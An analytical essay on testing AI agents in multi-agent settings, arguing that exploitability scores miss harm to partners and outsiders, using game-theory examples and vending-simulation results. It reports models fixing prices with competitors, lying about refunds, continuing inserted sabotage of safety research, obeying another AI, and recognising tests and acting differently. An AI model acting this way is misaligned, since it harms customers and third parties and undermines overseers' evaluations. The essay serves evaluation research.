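The developer's argument has four steps, each of which is plausible but fails in some cases. First, the testers found no partner that gains much from the agent, so no such partner exists. Second, if no partner can gain much, the agent's owner can't lose much. Third, if the owner can't lose much, the agent doesn't hurt the players it deals with. Fourth, if the agent doesn't hurt those players, it doesn't hurt anyone else.

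Failing to find an exploiter is weak evidence that none exists. The Go programs that Tseng and colleagues retrained stopped some known attacks but still lost to new ones.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the partner's gain is the owner's loss, so a small gain means a small loss. In other games, a partner can cause large losses while gaining nothing. In Halpern's bargaining game, nobody gains by leaving, but one departure cuts the payoff of those who stay from 2 to 0. An agent that refuses every threat gets a perfect exploitability score because a threatener can't gain anything from it. But if the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat, the owner ends up with 4 instead of 10 and a bystander loses 4.

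An agent that protects its owner well may still treat its partners badly. No partner can gain by exploiting an agent that always defects, but that agent earns 15 points against a cooperator and leaves it with 0. Both players can also do well while harming outsiders. A partner can gain only 1 point by exploiting tit-for-tat, but two tit-for-tat sellers keep prices high in every round and leave their customers with nothing.

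The Cooperative AI Foundation expects some of the behaviours that make groups of agents dangerous to appear only once agents pursue goals more steadily and are harder to exploit. If that is right, a fall in an agent's exploitability score is a reason to start testing it for harm to others.

### A model trained to withstand hostile agents

In one commercial model, self-protection came at the expense of others. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on pre-release tests, the training of the previous version, Opus 4.7, had focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

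The difference showed in Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers by email and haggles with them, and its score is the money it has at the end. Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 at the maximum reasoning setting and $7,971 at the lower "High" setting, while Opus 4.8 finished with $2,992 and $5,787, respectively. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 in one run for a "membership", and accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. But Andon Labs found no case in which Opus 4.8 lied about refunds or used its control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices, as recent Claude models had done.

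Opus 4.7 got the better payoff for itself, but Opus 4.8 treated others better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because the models differ in other ways too. Opus 4.8 also charged too much and often left its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs suspects that at the highest setting it reasoned for so long that it repeatedly had to condense its memory. Opus 4.8 still did harm in one run, when it agreed with its competitors to fix prices, charged about 34 per cent more for its main drinks and reported that the collusion had "held perfectly".

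### False alarms

An agent can also fail an exploitability test without being harmful. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent pays any invoice within 1 per cent of the agreed price, because a dispute would cost more than it saves. A supplier that knows this can add 1 per cent to every bill and gain €500 a year on orders worth €50,000. A search for exploiters will soon find this weakness. Yet the agent breaks no promises, starts no fights and costs third parties nothing, and its owner may have chosen the rule on purpose.

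The partner may gain without the agent losing anything. When the strategy that defects first and then copies its partner plays against its best exploiter, both sides get 6 points more than in self-play.

An alarm about an agent that always cooperates is partly justified. The agent may do no harm to its partner, but its owner can end up with nothing. This might happen to the operator of a business run by Opus 4.8.

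### The three strategies side by side

The table shows the worst cases derived in earlier sections for the three-round game. Lower numbers are better for the partner's gain and for conflict, and higher numbers are better for everything else.

| Agent's strategy | Agent's guaranteed payoff | Most a partner can gain | Lowest joint total | Points each side forgoes in the worst conflict | Lowest gain for customers (prices) | Lowest gain for riders (brake fault) |
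|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 18 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Always-defect wins three columns and always-cooperate wins the other three. Tit-for-tat wins none, although it comes second in five. It would win if joint welfare were measured as the product of the two payoffs, or the smaller of them, instead of the sum.

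Each column in a row may involve a different partner. Tit-for-tat gets its 2 points when its partner always defects, but customers get their 0 when its partner always cooperates. Adding up a row would therefore combine results that can't occur together.

### Which test for which claim

"Safe among other agents" can mean at least four things, and each needs a test of its own.

| Claim | Target | Admissible partners | Baseline |
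|---|---|---|---|
| It protects its user | The user's payoff | All partners if the agent can walk away, otherwise only those with whom a good result is possible | What the user would get without a deal |
| It does not start or escalate conflict | What both sides forgo | Peaceful partners for starting, partners that make one hostile move for escalating | The same agent's conduct with a peaceful partner |
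| It leaves other players no worse off | The partner's payoff, apart from the total | Partners that look after their own interests, including trusting ones | What the partner would get from whoever the agent replaces |
| It does not harm outsiders | The outsiders' loss | Friendly and profitable partners, and manipulative ones | What outsiders would get if the agent acted differently with the same partner |

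The user's baseline might be the next-best supplier's price. Exploitability can't replace the user's payoff as a measure, because an attacker may cause a large loss while gaining little. If the partner can ruin the result whatever the agent does, an unrestricted search for the worst partner gives every agent the same score, so the agent needs a way out or the partners must be restricted.

Testing whether an agent starts fights requires a different partner from testing whether it escalates them. In the first test, the partner never does anything hostile, so any harmful first move belongs to the agent. In the second, the partner can make one hostile move and then offer peace. An agent that always defects fails the first test. Tit-for-tat passes it, and in the second test it answers the single defection with one of its own, then goes back to cooperating. An agent that gives in to everything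 also passes both tests, so the user's payoff has to appear next to the result.

To support the claim about other players, the set of partners must include some that are trusting. In the three-round game, a partner's lowest possible score is 0 against an agent that always defects, 6 against tit-for-tat and 12 against an agent that always cooperates. If the baseline is the 3 points that each side gets from mutual defection, tit-for-tat and the agent that always cooperates pass with every partner. The agent that always defects passes with a partner that also always defects, but fails with any partner that cooperates even once, so a tester who uses only hardened opponents would never see that failure. If the baseline is the 12 points that a cooperative human buyer would have left the partner, the agent that always defects fails with every partner. Tit-for-tat then fails only with partners that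 defect before the last round. Those partners caused their own loss, which is the reason for admitting partners that look after their own interests.

Third parties mostly suffer when the agents cooperate well, so testing a claim about third-party safety requires friendly partners. The interests of partners and third parties can also conflict. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it, which broke its promise to them but gave customers cheaper drinks. This counts against the model under a claim about partners and in its favour under a claim about third parties. A developer who makes both claims has to say whether breaking a price-fixing agreement counts as harm to its other members.

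### Finding no bad partner and proving there is none

The table for the three-round game is close to a proof because it covers all eight sequences of partner moves. An agent that negotiates in words faces an unlimited number of possible partners, so testers can only sample partners or search among them.

Random sampling gives a limit on how common bad partners are. If 300 partners drawn at random all turn out harmless, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of that population is harmful:

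$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.01$$

But such a test would have a 97 per cent chance of missing a partner that makes up one in 10,000 of the population. In a market, the agent may also meet that partner more often than chance would predict, because a fraudster who knows the agent's weakness will seek the agent out.

A targeted search is better than sampling at finding bad partners, but when it finds none, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Lauffer and colleagues' search for the lowest payoff missed a weakness that their search for the highest regret exposed. Finding a bad partner is much stronger evidence, because one is enough to refute the claim that none exists.

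Proofs are also limited, because they apply to a fixed agent in a fixed game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports on 12,000 pairings of language models with prompts in five languages. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number changes nothing in game theory, but it changed how often the models cooperated, by amounts that varied across models and languages. A result for a 100-euro contract may therefore not hold for a 100,000-euro contract with the same structure.

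An owner can sometimes get a guarantee without studying the agent's behaviour. If the bicycle maker's agent has no authority to sign a contract above a certain price, no partner can make it pay more than that, including partners that nobody has thought of. This works because the owner's loss depends on something the owner controls. Customers' losses from high prices do not, so the claim about outsiders is harder to secure this way.

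### What can be said for exploitability

A good argument for measuring exploitability is that an exploitable agent can become a tool against others. An attacker who can steer the agent may use it to send spam or spread a false story, and money lost to fraudsters pays for more fraud. The AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, ran Opus 4.8 through 346 scenarios from Petri, an open-source tool that simulates users and tools. In a brief review, they found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour, in which the model followed instructions from another AI system. Tests for harm to outsiders should therefore include manipulative partners. But this doesn't establish that exploitability measures that harm, because an attacker can use an agent against a stranger without taking anything from the agent's owner.

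Another reply concerns what happens over time. If users abandon agents that others rob, harsher agents will replace them. In *CoopEval*'s simulated society without any mechanism to support cooperation, average welfare fell as the exploitable models disappeared. The three-round game shows how much protection is enough. Suppose a share $x$ of agents play tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and partners meet at random. Their average payoffs are

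$$12x + 2(1-x) = 2 + 10x \qquad \text{and} \qquad 7x + 3(1-x) = 3 + 4x$$

so tit-for-tat earns more as soon as its share exceeds one sixth. If always cooperate takes the place of tit-for-tat, it earns $12x$ and the defectors earn $3 + 12x$, which is 3 points more at every share. An agent therefore needs some protection to survive among defectors, but it doesn't need the highest guarantee. One point below the maximum is enough here.

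The vending simulations give mixed evidence on whether considerate agents lose out. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 over six runs of a version in which models compete, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. Vending Times, however, gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182. The two accounts either disagree about which model did best or describe different parts of the test.

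The third reply is that welfare targets require contested value judgements, while exploitability requires only the players' payoffs. This is true of the joint total, which depends on whether a euro counts the same for both companies, and of harm to outsiders, which depends on whose interests count. It is less true of conflict. Deciding whether both sides could have done better doesn't require weighing one against the other, although measuring the size of the loss does require a common scale. Testing only the owner's payoff also involves a value judgement, because it gives everyone else a weight of zero.

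### Reports, weights and floors

If several targets matter, a developer can publish them all, combine them into one score, or require a minimum on some and improve the others.

Publishing results for every target hides nothing, but each target needs its own search, and buyers must compare conflicting results. Sellers can also advertise whichever result looks best.

Weights produce a ranking, but they can rule out a sensible compromise. Suppose the score gives a weight $w$ to the agent's guaranteed payoff and $1-w$ to the lowest joint total. The three strategies then score

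$$6 - 3w \ \text{(always defect)}, \qquad 9 - 7w \ \text{(tit-for-tat)}, \qquad 15 - 15w \ \text{(always cooperate)}$$

Always cooperate wins if $w$ is below three quarters, and always defect wins if it is above. At exactly three quarters all three score 3.75. Tit-for-tat never wins outright, whatever the weight. Each time an agent cooperates with a constant defector, it loses 1 point and the total rises by 3, so tit-for-tat lies on a straight line between the other two, and no weighted sum can rank it above both of them. A weighted sum also allows a large profit to make up for harm to someone who never agreed to the trade.

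Requiring the agent to guarantee its owner a minimum score can make tit-for-tat, the compromise, the best choice. If the minimum is 2 points, always cooperate fails, and tit-for-tat has the higher joint total of the two remaining strategies. The result depends heavily on the minimum chosen, since only always defect meets a minimum of 3. Setting the minimum as a share of the best possible guarantee helps in longer games. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat guarantees 9 points and always defect 10, so both meet a minimum of 90 per cent.

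Floors also suit harm to outsiders, but they must vary by task. In the price game, any minimum gain for customers excludes tit-for-tat and always cooperate. In the game about the brake fault, any minimum for riders excludes always defect. The most defensible combination is probably a floor for the user that the user can set, a floor for outsiders in each type of task, and a comparison of joint results among the agents that meet both. Evaluators should also report the underlying numbers, because others may want to set different floors.

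### What developers and researchers measure now

Exploitability is one of 27 properties on the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of those that matter in agent interactions. Others include altruism, spite, coerciveness, trustworthiness and the tendency to search for outcomes that are better for everyone. The Foundation doesn't claim that any of them is desirable in itself, because a property's desirability depends on the agent's other properties and on where it operates. The exploitability entry covers whether an agent protects itself and whether it imposes costs on exploiters. Imposing costs would help in some settings and worsen conflicts in others.

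Affonso's study of 25 models shows why measuring a single property reveals little about a model. The models played competitive games in similar ways, with competitiveness scores between 0.28 and 0.38, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, five times per pairing. The other nine, which were stronger, played only fixed strategies, once each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat, a random player and one that punishes with ever longer runs of defection.

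The least cooperative model, GPT-5 Nano, was in the first group and the most cooperative, Claude Opus 4.6, was in the second, so the two ends of the range come from different sets of partners. The study's stated total of 51,906 trials is also lower than the 54,560 that the first design alone should have produced.

A fairer comparison uses what each model did after its partner's last move.

| Model | Cooperated after the partner cooperated | Cooperated after the partner defected |
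|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma lasts ten rounds. In each round, both players get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the cooperation rates above held throughout the game, GPT-5 Nano would earn about 9.9 points against a constant defector, and Opus 4.6 would earn about 8.6 because it almost always cooperates in the first round. A partner that always cooperates would earn less than 1 point with GPT-5 Nano and about 28 with Opus. These figures are rough, because the rates pool several games and Opus cooperates less in the last round. Still, testing the models against a hostile partner would hardly distinguish them, while measuring a trusting partner's score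 would separate them clearly. Llama's partner, by contrast, can learn to defect in order to make Llama cooperate.

Affonso averaged the rates over opponents and didn't look for the worst one, but his data are public, so anyone could find the worst of the 13 fixed strategies for each target.

Developers' own reports concentrate on other risks. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 describes agent tests covering malicious use, influence campaigns and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic's summary of the agent tests for Opus 5 lists the same three subjects. The prompt-injection tests come closest to a worst-case search, because the attackers adapt to the model and outsiders could compete to break it in a week-long live contest. These tests measure whether the attacker takes control. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several of these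 settings, although Anthropic reports that its product safeguards closed the gap in practice.

The AI Security Institute tested whether an early version of Opus 4.8, working as a research agent inside an AI company, would sabotage safety research, which is a form of third-party harm. The model never did so on its own. In a second set-up, the testers inserted invented earlier steps in which the sabotage had already begun, and the model continued it 1 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The inserted steps act somewhat like an accomplice who has started the sabotage. The institute advises caution because it covered few scenarios and the invented steps were artificial.

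Evidence of how models treat other businesses comes mainly from the vending simulations, which score a model on its own balance. Andon Labs judges its treatment of others by reading the transcripts. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of internal business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Andon Labs suggests that Fable 5 may have colluded more because it dealt with other agents much more. That would matter for a worst-case test, since a model that rarely deals with other agents may look harmless only because no one has drawn it into a conversation.

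### Whether a strange partner gives the test away

Worst-case partners can behave in ways that real ones rarely do, such as a supplier turning down every offer or a stranger proposing a cartel in the first message. A model may therefore treat the interaction as a test and behave differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation considers this risk especially high in simulations that look nothing like the settings where agents now work.

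Models can recognise tests. Anthropic asked Opus 4.8 to rate how likely each of a set of transcripts was to be a synthetic evaluation. The model easily separated fully simulated sessions from 89 real ones, but had more trouble with sessions that began with a long stretch of real work and added a few invented turns. The AI Security Institute found that it could tell real data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79 per cent accuracy. Anthropic blames stylistic and narrative clues in text written by language models. These measurements compare whole sessions, so they can't show whether an extreme partner makes a test easier to recognise.

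Watching for models that voice their suspicions is not enough. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that frontier models voiced suspicions at an extremely low rate in its tests, and treats this rate as a lower bound because a model may be aware without writing it down.

Recognising a simulation doesn't always make a model behave better. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often knew it was in one. In one run it decided that the simulation allowed price coordination and went ahead. In another it turned down a proposal to collude because this was "probably against the rules". A worst-case score could therefore be too high or too low. Anthropic reports that the model's behaviour changed only modestly when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, which is some reassurance about the tests that Anthropic ran. *Construct validity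 of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the card is more reassuring than its evidence justifies, because of evaluation awareness and the use of very similar models as judges, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

A tester could use Anthropic's rating question to check whether the worst partner makes the model suspect a test. The tester would run the same task with an ordinary partner and with the worst one, and after each run ask the model to rate how likely it is that the run was a test. If the rating is higher with the worst partner, the tester could search again among partners that the model finds believable. The result would then be easier to trust for everyday dealings but less useful as evidence about fraud, because real fraudsters also make offers that look staged.
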